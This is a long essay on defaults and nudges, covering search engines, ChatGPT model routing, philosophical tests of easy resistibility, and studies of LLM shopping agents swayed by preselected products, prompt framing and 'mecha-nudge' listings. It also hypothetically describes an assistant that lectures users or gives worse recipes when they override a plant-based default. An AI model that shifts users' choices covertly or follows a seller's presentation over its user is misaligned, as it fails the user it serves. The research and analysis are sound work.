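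So of the 82 percent who kept the donor default, only about half would have become donors under either rule. The rest were donors because of the default, though most of them seem to have had no objection, since 79 percent of people agreed to be donors when they had to choose. The opt-in default served them much worse because it left them as non-donors. Yet 58 percent of people kept that default, and a government could have cited this majority as proof that most citizens didn't want to donate.

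A company with a single default sees only one of these numbers. Suppose 90 percent of users who get a plant-based recipe never ask for another. To interpret that figure, the company would have to give a random group of users a meat recipe by default and count how many asked for a plant-based one. If 88 percent did, the default changed the outcome for only about 2 percent of users. If 12 percent did, it changed the outcome for about 78 percent. In the first case, the company could fairly say that its default mostly matched what users wanted, but in the second it would need more evidence, because the counts alone can't distinguish users who agreed with the default from those who kept it out of inertia.

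Without making such a comparison, neither company can use the 90 percent figure to show that users who disagree with the default override it.

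## Defaults in software, assistants and AI agents

Google handles about 90 percent of the world's web searches and spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. It has told critics that competition is "only a click away", in other words that nobody is forced to use Google. How well this answers them depends on why people stay. Someone who prefers Google loses nothing by having it as the default, but the option to switch is of little use to someone who never thinks about the setting.

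### Preference and inattention in web search

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to tell these people apart. They recruited 2,354 Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and a browser extension recorded which search engine each person used. The results cover 1,461 people who kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google at the start, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing. Most of the Google users landed at random in one of three groups:

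- **Active choice.** They had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got step-by-step help with setting it.
- **Changed default.** They could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody reminded them to change back.
- **Paid trial.** They could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice.

Only 1.2 percent of Google users in the active-choice group, who had to choose a search engine, picked Bing. It seems that nearly all of them would have chosen Google anyway, although 56 percent of Google users had given the browser's default as a reason for using it in the opening survey. Among Bing users who had to choose, 14 percent moved to Google, but this was only a handful of people because the group had just 32 members.

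In the changed-default group, 81 percent took the $10. A week later, after days of being free to switch back, they were still doing 66 percent of their searches on Bing. After two months the figure was 46 percent, though almost none of these people would have chosen Bing if asked.

Allcott and colleagues sent an exit survey to some of those who stayed with Bing. Of these, 38 percent said they wanted to keep using it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. If those answers are typical, roughly a fifth of everyone who took the $10 was still using Bing two months later out of neglect.

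The paid trial gives another estimate of inattention. People who completed it had to choose a search engine again after two weeks, so those who stayed with Bing did so deliberately. At the end of the study, those who had completed the trial did 35 percent of their searches on Bing, 11 percentage points less than people who were not asked to choose. This gap probably understates inattention, because the trial gave people longer to get used to Bing and may have attracted those who minded it least.

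#### How much the click matters

Allcott and colleagues combine the possible causes in one formula. Long after people have installed a browser, the share of them who have moved from its default to the alternative is

*s* = (1 − φ) × *S*(Δ − σ(1 − δ)).

Here φ (phi) is the share of people who never think about the setting. Δ (delta) is how much better the alternative seems than the default, and is negative if it seems worse. σ (sigma) is the one-time effort of switching, which matters less the more weight people give to the future (δ). *S* converts the result into the share of attentive people whose personal taste for the alternative is strong enough to make them switch.

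The researchers fitted this model to their data and estimated that σ was negligible and φ was 34 percent. Since *s* can't exceed 1 − φ, even a far better search engine could win over only about two thirds of the people who start with its rival. Google is right that switching is already easy, so making it easier would hardly help.

People also keep using a default that gets worse. For some participants on the paid trial, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so that the best links on each page came last. They rated Bing lower than other participants did, but its share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, but the true effect could also be as large as 9 points.

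#### Preferences that change with use

A third of those who switched to Bing for the trial kept it when they had to choose again, while about 1 percent of people who hadn't tried it chose it. In the exit survey, 66 percent of the trial participants who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it; participants could give both answers.

The standard "as judged by themselves" is hard to apply here, because similar people judge the product differently before and after using it. The later judgement is better informed, though it may partly reflect habit. Someone who wants assistants to suggest plant-based meals could argue that people who would never ask for a chickpea curry may come to like it, and that asking them beforehand only measures what they are used to.

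In a simulation by Allcott and colleagues, making Bing the default on every browser raised its market share by 39 percentage points but left the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people stayed with Bing despite strongly preferring Google. In another simulation, browsers started with Bing and later asked people to choose. Google lost 15 percentage points of market share, and users were about as well off as before. An assistant could copy this by suggesting plant-based meals for two weeks and then asking whether to continue. However, nobody in the experiment faced that arrangement, and two weeks of unwanted meals is a bigger imposition than two weeks of an unwanted search engine.

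Many people also care little which search engine they use. A payment of $1 moved 31 percent of searches to Bing for two weeks, although even at $25 about a quarter stayed with Google. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general and had signed up to take paid surveys, so they may be more willing than most people to switch for a dollar and better at finding the settings page.

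### Choosing a model in ChatGPT

Assistants have settings too, and the best figures are on which model answers. A reasoning model works through a problem before replying, which takes longer but helps with hard questions. ChatGPT users once had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which *Introducing GPT-5* describes as a unified system, in which a router sorts incoming questions and sends some to a fast model and others to a reasoning model.

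OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of paying Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the figures, thought they showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from the standard model, GPT-4o.

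That is probably right, but the figures come from a company comparing two periods, with no control group. The launch changed more than the router and drew attention to reasoning models. The figures also count users per day, so they would usually miss a subscriber who picked a reasoning model once a week for a difficult spreadsheet. Under the new system, users could get reasoning without asking for it, so the 24 percent partly reflects OpenAI's judgement of which questions called for it, not just how many subscribers wanted it.

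In December 2025 OpenAI reversed the change for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. It stopped switching models automatically and sent their questions to the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, by default. If people choose a reasoning model as rarely as they did before GPT-5, most of those users will have gone back to quick answers without deciding to.

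By 2026 the default model for free users was GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI's help page states that they have no access to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*, The Decoder complained that free users no longer get any of the company's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna is better than the previous free default. The Decoder accepted this, and the two claims can both be true. But because free users can't switch to Sol, Luna is a limit as well as a default.

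#### The users who kept GPT-4o

The replacement of GPT-4o shows how a company can misuse a low override rate. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, but some users who had grown attached to its warm and flattering manner protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it. In early 2026 the company withdrew it from ChatGPT again. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* gave as one reason that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

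But OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out. The 0.1 percent figure is a share of all users, most of whom could not have chosen GPT-4o. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users had been subscribers, 0.1 percent of all users would have been 2 percent of those with the option, which is still a small minority. Yet these people had made the effort to leave the default every day, which suggests that they cared about the choice more than most users care about any setting.

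OpenAI had other reasons for retiring older models, including improvements in its newer ones, and no company can maintain every old product. But when few people use an option, that is partly because the company made something else the default. A company that removes options for low use can therefore remove alternatives that people rarely chose because of its own default.

### Agents that face a default

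An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as clicking through a shop's website to buy something. There it encounters the defaults that the shop set for human customers. We might expect the agent to ignore them, since it doesn't get bored with forms or put off chores.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a decision task that psychologists had already used with people. They sometimes labelled one option as the default, offered a suggestion before or after the model chose, or highlighted part of the information. The models responded to these nudges more strongly than people did. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or giving them examples, made their decisions more like people's, but a difference remained. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

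#### Shopping for dinner

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models on a task close to the recipe example. A user is cooking for friends tomorrow and asks the agent to buy the missing items from an online supermarket. The agent opens the shop in a browser and picks one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk, bread and pasta. It can revise its choices on a summary page before confirming.

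The researchers ran 3,600 agents, built on a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A third of the agents saw a neutral shop, a third saw a shop with one product in each category already selected, and a third saw one product presented as having the highest customer satisfaction. The favoured product varied between agents, so if a nudge had no effect, that product would get about half the purchases, the same share as in the neutral shop.

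| | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral shop | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product with the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

With reasoning off, agents chose a product in about 92 percent of purchases when the shop preselected it and about 8 percent when the shop preselected its rival. That is a *d* of about 2 on the scale Jachimowicz and colleagues used for human defaults, roughly three times their average of 0.68. With high reasoning, it falls to about 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair because hardly anyone cares as much about pasta brands as about organ donation. But the agents also responded more strongly than the people in the earlier experiment from which Halimeh and colleagues adapted their shop.

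The effect varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84 percent of the time with reasoning off and 48 percent with high reasoning, so reasoning removed the effect entirely for that model. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it almost every time. With the customer-satisfaction claim, by contrast, reasoning strengthened the effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which followed the claim 91 percent of the time with reasoning off and 99 percent with high reasoning.

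Halimeh and colleagues explain this with the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slower, reflective one. A preselected box works on someone who isn't thinking, so more thinking weakens its effect. A claim about satisfied customers is information, and an agent that reasons more gives it more weight. The researchers use the theory only to describe behaviour, and don't suggest that the models have minds built this way.

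They count both responses as susceptibility, which seems too harsh when the agent is responding to the customer-satisfaction claim. The user had said nothing about what her friends like, and other customers' satisfaction was some of the best evidence on the page. A sensible person might use it too. Keeping the preselected pasta is harder to defend, although someone who took the preselection for advice might do the same. Both the claim and the preselection are a problem because the shop controls them and the agent can't easily check them.

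Every agent also received the same instructions, to choose the products it preferred, so the experiment can't show what happens when a user asks for the cheapest milk or for nothing containing dairy. An agent might follow a default only when its user hasn't specified what they want. That would be much less worrying, but users leave many choices open, and the reason for having an agent is to avoid specifying everything.

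#### Four ways of saying "you can change this"

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, studied defaults that affect other people. Seven models each played two games as a member of a group of four.

In the resource game, a player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a common pool, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. The group does best if everyone takes about 11 or 12. Players who each act in their own interest will take about 18, and if the total goes above 92, the resource collapses. In the contribution game, a player contributes between 0 and 30 to a shared project. If the contributions reach 60, the project goes ahead. Otherwise, the players lose what they contributed.

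The researchers filled in a number beforehand and measured how much more likely the model became to give that number:

pull = (probability of the number when filled in) − (probability of the same number with no default).

If a model has a 5 percent probability of choosing 26 tokens when no number is filled in, and a 65 percent probability when 26 is already filled in, the pull is 0.60. One of four sentences appeared beside the filled-in number. The table gives the average pull for each sentence, with *N* standing for the number.

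| Sentence beside the number | Resource game | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value *N* has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of *N* is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests *N*; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

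All four sentences leave the model equally free to choose another number, but the effect of the default varies a good deal. For example, when the default was 26, a number that no sensible strategy recommends, GPT-5.4 gave it a probability of 27 percent under the "pre-selected" sentence and 88 percent under the "pre-filled" one. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, took a default of 18 almost every time under three of the sentences and almost never under "select whatever number you prefer". In the resource game, that sentence weakened both greedy and cooperative defaults.

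Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is playing. Their evidence that wording matters is good, but their evidence that it matters more than the model is weaker. In the resource game, the average pull differs by at most 0.29 between sentences, while the results for any one sentence have a standard deviation of about 0.4 across models and default values. Some models also hardly responded to the wording. GPT-5.1 gave the senseless 26 a probability of at least 92 percent under every sentence, and Llama 3.3 never gave it more than 1 percent. It is safer to conclude that nobody can predict how strongly an agent will follow a default from the model or the wording alone.

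They also found that a default had a stronger pull when it conflicted with the number the model would most likely have given without one. At least part of this is arithmetic, since a model that already gives 18 with a probability of 80 percent can become at most 20 percentage points likelier to give it, while the probability of a number it would never have chosen can rise by up to 100.

The models played each game once, with step-by-step reasoning turned off in those that had it. The supermarket experiment suggests that reasoning would have weakened some of these effects. In an earlier study with people, the effect of a default on the resource game faded over repeated rounds after the researchers removed the default, and the same might happen with agents.

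### Pages that suit machines

If AI agents respond to how a page presents its options, sellers have a reason to write pages for those agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice noticeably worse for people. They define it by its effects, as Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge, so a seller can produce one unintentionally by copying a successful competitor.

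They looked for such changes in more than six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. First, they had one of OpenAI's models decide whether to select each listing. Then they trained a smaller model to predict those decisions, once with the listing's text and once without it. The more the text improved its predictions, the more usable information the listing contained.

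The researchers measure this in bits. Without the text, a fair yes-or-no guess gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent. If the text raises that to 80 percent, it has supplied log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. Certainty would be 1 bit. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits, and later ones averaged 0.143 bits more, roughly equivalent to a rise from 78 to 86 percent. When people judged listings from the same sample, the researchers found little or no change in the information they could use.

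Several checks support the result. Having an AI rewrite the older listings raised the figure by only 0.018 bits, so AI-polished prose doesn't explain the result. Drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no change over the same period. Categories such as art, where buyers tend to dislike AI, also showed no change, while electronics changed more than average.

But the measure tracks how predictable an agent's decision is, and a listing can also become predictable by being easy to reject. The word "junk" makes the decision easier to predict, just as "scarce" does. The timing also raises doubt, because the figure jumped soon after ChatGPT came out, when it could not yet browse live listings and sellers had few shopping agents to write for. The figure then fell, and rose again after ChatGPT gained live search in late 2024, which fits the theory much better. Since all the data come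 from one snapshot in late 2025, the older listings are also those that had survived for at least three years, and they may differ from new ones for reasons unrelated to AI. Frey and Ethayarajh claim only a pattern, not that ChatGPT caused it or that sellers intended it.

### When software does the overriding

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to buy ingredients for dinner, and the supermarket's website has beef mince already selected. The agent may leave it selected. The supermarket can truthfully say that its customer was free to pick lentils, but she never saw the page, and her agent made the choice. That choice may have depended on the size of the model, a reasoning setting and the sentence beside the option.

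She can change her assistant's own defaults by asking. The supermarket's default is harder to change, because she has to guess that it exists and give her agent an instruction that will outweigh it. Reducing the number of clicks won't help, since the agent found the other product easily and still left the first one in the basket.

Halimeh and colleagues suggest two remedies, which they haven't tested. An agent could check important actions against the user's stated criteria before carrying them out, and a website could mark a preselected option in its code so that an agent could recognise and discount it. The check can catch only what the user thought to mention, and the results from the two games suggest that the wording of the mark could matter as much as its presence.

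People with good causes can exploit the same weakness. A supermarket that preselected oat milk for the sake of cows might change what agents buy far more than what human shoppers buy. It would also have less of an excuse for influencing agents this way, because a human shopper who keeps the oat milk has at least been shown it. The agent's purchase still goes into the customer's order history, and an assistant that later checks that history to learn what she likes will find oat milk.

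## When an override is easy enough to count

In one field experiment on school lunches, parents who did not want the preselected menu had to telephone to change it. Every parent kept the unhealthy menu when it was preselected, and 98 percent kept the healthy one when it was. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, doubts that either figure reflects what the parents wanted. Yet the phone call would count as an override if the only requirement were that the other option remain available.

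The bioethicist Yashar Saghai sets a stricter test in *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (2013). He agrees that an influence must leave people with at least the options they had before, but adds that they must be able to reject the influence easily if they want to.

### Easy resistibility

Saghai calls this further requirement easy resistibility. A person can easily resist an influence when three things are true:

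1. She has the capacity to become aware of the pressure on her.
2. She has the capacity to inhibit the response that the pressure triggers.
3. Neither the influence nor her situation makes it much harder to use those capacities.

Moles builds the same requirement into his definition of a nudge, because it "goes deeper than merely preserving the choice set".

An experiment that Saghai cites shows how an influence can leave people's options in place and still be hard to resist. An investigator led people to believe, falsely, that they had liked asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Afterwards they wanted to eat asparagus more and were willing to pay more for it. They could still choose other vegetables, but they could not easily resist the influence of a memory they didn't know was false. Saghai calls this kind of influence a behavioural prod.

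An influence can pass the test without being announced. Saghai points to evidence that people unconsciously monitor their own responses and tend to notice when those responses conflict with their aims. A user who was looking forward to chicken, for example, will probably notice that the recipe has none. But if a user has no preference, the recipe can't conflict with her aims. Saghai thinks his test does not apply to her, because the test is whether she could easily refuse if she wanted to, and she has no such wish. He leaves open whether influencing her is permissible. This is a serious gap for a plant-based default, which would probably mostly affect people who don't much mind what they eat.

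In practice, the condition about a person's situation often matters most. Saghai's example is a television advertisement for a drug, in which a monotonous voice reads the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist the advertisement's influence, but not easily. Time pressure, fatigue, anxiety, distraction and deference to authority also weaken resistance. Several of these apply to someone with two hungry children who asks for a quick dinner at half past six.

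Saghai judges how easy an override is by what he would expect of a normal member of the group that a policy targets. *Shifting the concept of nudge*, a reply to him, argues that ease should be judged from the perspective of the person being influenced. The choice of standard makes a large practical difference for an assistant with millions of users, because a default that the average user can easily resist can be hard for a great many others. Saghai partly allows for this by holding health promoters responsible for a policy's foreseeable effects on people who are more vulnerable than most.

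He also doesn't think that passing the test makes an influence acceptable. Some choices, such as certain ones about reproduction or dying, shape a person's life so much that others should have as little control over them as possible. The man deciding whether to take a job abroad could reasonably claim the same protection, while someone choosing dinner would have a much weaker claim to it.

### Resisting without knowing

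De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, reject the condition about awareness. They imagine Jacob, who has avoided unhealthy food for years. The head of his company wants to sell more of the expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the canteen put them at eye level. Jacob looks for something healthier and takes it. He doesn't know that the placement affects anybody, or that someone arranged it for that purpose, yet he seems to have resisted the nudge easily. De Marco and Douglas conclude that a person resists a nudge whenever she intentionally acts contrary to what it was meant to make her do.

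By that standard, a committed meat-eater who replies "with chicken, please" has resisted the chickpea default even if she doesn't know the default exists, which seems right. But Jacob had it easier, because the healthier food was in the same canteen and he only had to look, while an assistant that offers one recipe doesn't display the others.

De Marco and Douglas separate three kinds of fact that a nudge might conceal: how someone has arranged the options, what effect the arrangement has, and who intended that effect. Jacob could see the arrangement and needed nothing more. But a user can't tell from a single curry suggestion that the assistant suggests plant-based meals whenever nobody mentions a diet. She doesn't need to understand the psychology of defaults, but if she has no firm plan for dinner, knowing the rule would help her.

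### Five checks on an assistant

Saghai's conditions describe a person's abilities, so a company would have to turn them into questions about the product to use them on an assistant. The table shows five such questions applied to the recipe default and to a reminder to take a break after a long session.

| Check | Plant-based recipe | Break reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user tell that a default is at work? | Only if the assistant mentions it | Yes, because it interrupts her |
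| Does she know what to say or where to click? | Yes for one dinner, less surely for all future ones | She can see how to dismiss it, but perhaps not how to turn it off |
| Does the override last across conversations? | Only if she saves an instruction and the assistant follows it | Only if she finds the setting |
| Does the assistant comply without argument or a worse answer? | Yes, if the chicken recipe is as good as the curry and comes without a lecture | Yes, if the conversation resumes where it stopped |
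| Does overriding take about as much effort as accepting? | Nearly, for one dinner | Yes, if "keep going" is as prominent as "take a break" |

The recipe default is easy to undo a single time, but it is hard to notice. The reminder is impossible to miss, but getting rid of it can be tiresome for a novelist who works at night and might dismiss it forty times a month. Saghai notes that people have a limited capacity to inhibit their responses and can use it up, so an override she has to repeat every night is worth less than one that lasts.

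Arguing with the user also makes an override harder, because she has to resist each objection, perhaps from a source she regards as an authority. A worse answer is harder to detect, since she sees only the one she gets. A company could check for worse answers by producing chicken recipes with and without the default, then asking cooks who don't know which is which to compare them.

Accepting a default takes no effort, so overriding it is always at least slightly harder. How much the difference matters is partly a factual question. Lemken counts an opt-out as costly if it takes more than a minute, costs more than about a euro, or is impossible for some people. In a laboratory experiment by Ghesla and colleagues, which he reviews, 34 percent of people kept a preselected donation when they could change it freely, and 59 percent kept it when they had to solve small puzzles first. The puzzles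 therefore seem to account for about two in five of the people who kept the donation in the second group.

A design meant to protect the user's freedom can still add effort to an override. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a blueprint for AI assistance in virtual and augmented reality, requires that people be able to contest and override what the system does. In one of its examples, a floating calendar highlights recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before the user overrides her rest days. She may welcome this step if she chose the rest days herself, but if the system chose them, she has to confirm her change even though she never had to confirm the system's choice.

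### A design that passes on paper

Suppose a company describes its plant-based default on a help page and adds a switch called "Sustainable suggestions" to the settings menu. Users can turn the switch off with one click, and it stays off. The company also instructs the model to provide meat recipes on request. This default could meet all five criteria in the table.

Suppose a tired user asks for a quick dinner. She has never read the help page and couldn't tell from the switch's name that it concerns meat. She gets a lentil stew and asks for chicken. The assistant gives her a chicken recipe, but it opens with a sentence on carbon emissions and leaves out cooking times, which the stew recipe included. The next evening it suggests lentils again, because she changed only one reply and not the setting, and by Thursday she has stopped asking for chicken.

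The company's checklist covered what a user could do if she knew about every option. A better test would recruit people who say they want meat, let them use the assistant at their normal dinner time for two weeks, and count how many get meat recipes without asking repeatedly. The company should report the results for beginners separately, because the average could be good even if beginners struggle.

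### What a designer can vary

Lemken reviewed 61 articles on defaults and identified six features that a designer can change:

- the initial state, meaning whether people previously faced an unwanted default or an active choice
- how costly it is to opt out
- the psychological mechanism, such as inertia or an implied recommendation
- how visible the choice is
- whether everyone gets the same default
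- whether the designer discloses the intention to influence

In a buffet that Lemken describes, the kitchen took the butter off the counter but let diners ask the staff for it, and consumption fell from 0.7 to 0.3 packets per person. An assistant that offers a single recipe similarly makes meat available on request. Lemken considers such arrangements less visible than a ticked box on a form, where people can at least read what the designer has chosen. He thinks low visibility is a smaller problem for frequent choices, since people learn from the results. That reasoning applies to choosing dinner, but not to a rare decision such as whether to emigrate.

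Some alternatives keep much of a default's influence while showing people the options. In a restaurant study, labelling a dish "dish of the day" raised its share of orders from about 34 to 60 percent, although diners could still see the rest of the menu. In another experiment, people chose on a mock government website whether to have an electronic identity card. Without a default, 46 percent chose one. About three quarters did when the site preselected the card or stated that 77 percent of people had opted for it, and 87 percent did when it used both.

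An assistant could show a chickpea curry beside a chicken one, label the chickpea curry as its suggestion, and probably still influence many dinners. Lemken thinks combining a default with a description of this kind increases the default's effect without making it less legitimate. As he recognises, this depends on the description being true. It may also depend on how much pressure the description adds. His ratings of legitimacy are qualitative judgements, and few of the studies varied one feature while holding the others constant.

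### Whether disclosure weakens a default

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". If he is right, a default will lose some of its effect when a company tells users about it. Researchers have tested this mainly by adding a message beside the default.

In a 2018 experiment by Hendrik Bruns and others, people could give money to a climate protection fund. According to Lemken, they gave €1.82 on average when no amount was preselected and €2.95 when the form preselected €8. Participants who also read that the preselected amount might influence them, or that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, gave about €3.

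*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reports that most other experiments have had similar results. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) found that disclosing a default didn't affect people's choices in a hypothetical decision about end-of-life treatment. Steffel and colleagues (2016) ran a series of experiments with real and hypothetical choices, and disclosure made a difference in only one. It reduced choices of luxury fittings for an apartment but not of environmentally friendly ones, perhaps because buyers suspected that the luxury default benefited the seller. Among the studies of defaults with real stakes, only Gråd and colleagues (2021) found that disclosure weakened the default. It reduced the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62 to 50 percent.

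Disclosure may even strengthen a default. *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use* (Bruns and Paunov, 2021) counted 33 results in which disclosure made a nudge more effective, 52 in which it made no difference and two in which it made the nudge less effective. This count ignores the size of each effect. A working paper, *‘Fear of the Light’?* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues), combined 114 results and found an average difference close to zero. The published version, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), added newer studies, separated people's choices from their opinions, and found that disclosure had a medium-sized positive effect on choices.

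That effect disappeared when they used only studies that included a group with no nudge. Few studies had one, so this analysis could easily have missed a real effect. But without such a group, researchers can't tell whether the message changed the influence of the default or influenced people by itself. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which the message seemed to have a larger effect than the default it disclosed.

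Trust is one possible explanation. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports that fewer people opted out when the organisation disclosed the default at the start, and suggests that silence can make the organisation seem insincere. Michaelsen notes that findings on whether people feel deceived have been inconsistent. *Transparent by choice* reports two studies with 364 people, who distinguished voluntary disclosure from disclosure required by law. Voluntary disclosure made them more likely to accept a digital default.

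Disclosure can make an override harder if it works by winning trust. De Marco and Douglas imagine an employer who tells staff that it chose the pension default to increase their savings. Staff may reasonably take this as advice from someone who knows more than they do, and become less inclined to opt out. An assistant that explains why it suggested chickpeas might likewise persuade more people to cook them. But those people would at least have a reason to consider, which they wouldn't have without the explanation.

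Many participants also failed to take in what the researchers told them. In several studies that Michaelsen reviews, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60 percent noticed it when a message pointed it out. A default can survive disclosure because many people never notice what was disclosed. Only two of the studies that Bruns and colleagues combined took place outside a laboratory or online experiment, so there is little evidence about how busy people respond in ordinary life.

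### Informed but still inert

People can read and understand the message and still not get round to changing the default. That is the objection a company would face if it said that most users had agreed to the default because they understood the message and kept it.

Lemken is not very worried about inertia, because he thinks people keep their autonomy if they recognise the choice and know they can refuse. He expects those with strong preferences to refuse. The Afghan savings experiment gives some reason for doubt, since some employees who knew they could start saving with a text message did so only once they had to choose.

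The number of people who keep a disclosed default doesn't show whether they want it. Lemken points out that disclosure might change who keeps a default without changing how many do. If ten users who dislike lentils opt out after reading the message, and ten others stay because it persuades them, the total will be the same although more people are getting what they want. To test whether disclosure helps, a company could disclose the default to a random half of its users, wait a few weeks, and then ask everyone to make an active choice. If disclosure had worked, users who had kept the default after being told about it would reject it less often than those who had kept it without being told.

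The permanent setting is the change users are most likely to put off, so the assistant could offer it in the same message that discloses the default and let users make the change by replying yes: "I suggest plant-based recipes unless you ask for meat. Shall I include meat from now on?"

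## Whether a default bypasses the user's reasoning

A default can be easy to override and still influence people without giving them reasons to consider. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object to nudges on this ground in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), quoted at length in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018). They distinguish freedom, which depends on the options a person has, from autonomy, which is how much she controls her own evaluations and deliberation. A default hardly affects freedom, but it can "push" people towards an option without persuading them, so that what they do partly reflects the tactics of whoever arranged the choice.

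Hausman and Welch think that influencing people covertly can be worse than openly forcing them. They give the example of a government that gets people to brush their teeth more often by flashing a message on television too briefly for anyone to notice. They suggest that this may threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who puts the belt on to avoid the penalty has still decided to do so, while the person brushing his teeth has lost some control over his own decision.

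The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff similarly objects that nudges aim to "deliberately circumvent people's rational and deliberating faculties" (quoted in Moles). Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that paternalistic nudges try to correct flaws in deliberation by relying on the mechanisms that cause those flaws. A pension default, for example, uses the same inertia that kept employees from signing up.

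Defenders can reply that the employee ends up with the pension she wanted. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, point out that this reply judges rationality by outcomes. The default has helped her choose rationally if a choice only has to satisfy her preferences to be rational, but not if it must also come from a good process.

They also distinguish between nudges that trigger mental shortcuts, nudges that block them, and nudges that inform. Most critics object only to the ones that trigger shortcuts, as defaults usually do. Hausman and Welch accept active choice, for instance, because it counteracts people's weaknesses without pushing them towards a particular option.

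Hausman and Welch also concede that influence nobody can avoid must be permissible, and that influence is less troubling if people's decisions would have been just as distorted without it. Both concessions seem to cover a chickpea default, since an assistant asked for one dinner has to suggest something. But Hausman and Welch insist that deliberately shaping a choice still imposes one agent's will on another, even when an unplanned arrangement would have had as much influence. By that standard, a company imposes its will on users when it picks chickpeas to reduce meat-eating, but not when its assistant defaults to chicken without anyone having planned it.

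### Manipulation and taking advantage

Bypassing someone's reasoning sounds like manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Nozick's test is whether a person preferred her situation before someone changed it. Robert Noggle looks at her state of mind instead. As Moles explains Noggle's account, there are ideals for what people believe, want and feel, and manipulators try to move others away from them. If Rose wants to visit her ill mother, someone could manipulate her by weakening that desire, making it too strong, or making her feel guilty about something that doesn't merit guilt. Manipulation does not have to be secret. A father may know that his child is wailing to get more cake and still give in.

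On this account, most defaults are not manipulative, because they leave people's beliefs, desires and emotions unchanged. Warning people that potatoes contain L-ascorbic acid is a manipulative nudge, because the chemical sounds dangerous but is vitamin C. An assistant could put people off chicken in the same way by telling them that it contains pyridoxine, which is vitamin B6.

A default usually relies on people's existing tendency to stay with what they have. Moles compares this to a salesman who makes a sale by taking advantage of a customer's exhaustion, which he didn't cause. He calls this "cognitive opportunism" and counts defaults as an example, though he is unsure whether such opportunism is a form of manipulation.

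He thinks opportunism needs a justification even when it leaves people no worse off. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Victor Tadros, David could save a drowning child by getting his favourite shirt wet, but instead hauls the child out with a claw hammer through the eye. The child is better off than if David had done nothing, but David has still acted wrongly. Similarly, a company cannot justify a default just by saying that its users would have been inattentive anyway.

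Moles points out that defaults do not create people's tendency to keep them. This is truer of a pension form than of an assistant, because a company can train an assistant to sound confident. A user may then accept a suggestion she would have questioned if the assistant had sounded more tentative. If the assistant sounds more certain than the evidence warrants, she forms a false belief about how good the suggestion is. On Noggle's account, a company that intended this would be manipulating her.

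On Noggle's account, whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals that the influencer thinks should guide the other person. Moles mentions this awkward feature in a footnote. Suppose two companies have their assistants add the same upsetting paragraph about broiler chickens to a recipe. One believes that people should feel worse about eating chicken. The other thinks the concern is exaggerated but wants to sell bean burgers. On Noggle's account, only the second company is manipulating people. The account captures what is wrong with insincerity, but it gives users little protection against a sincere company with strange ideals.

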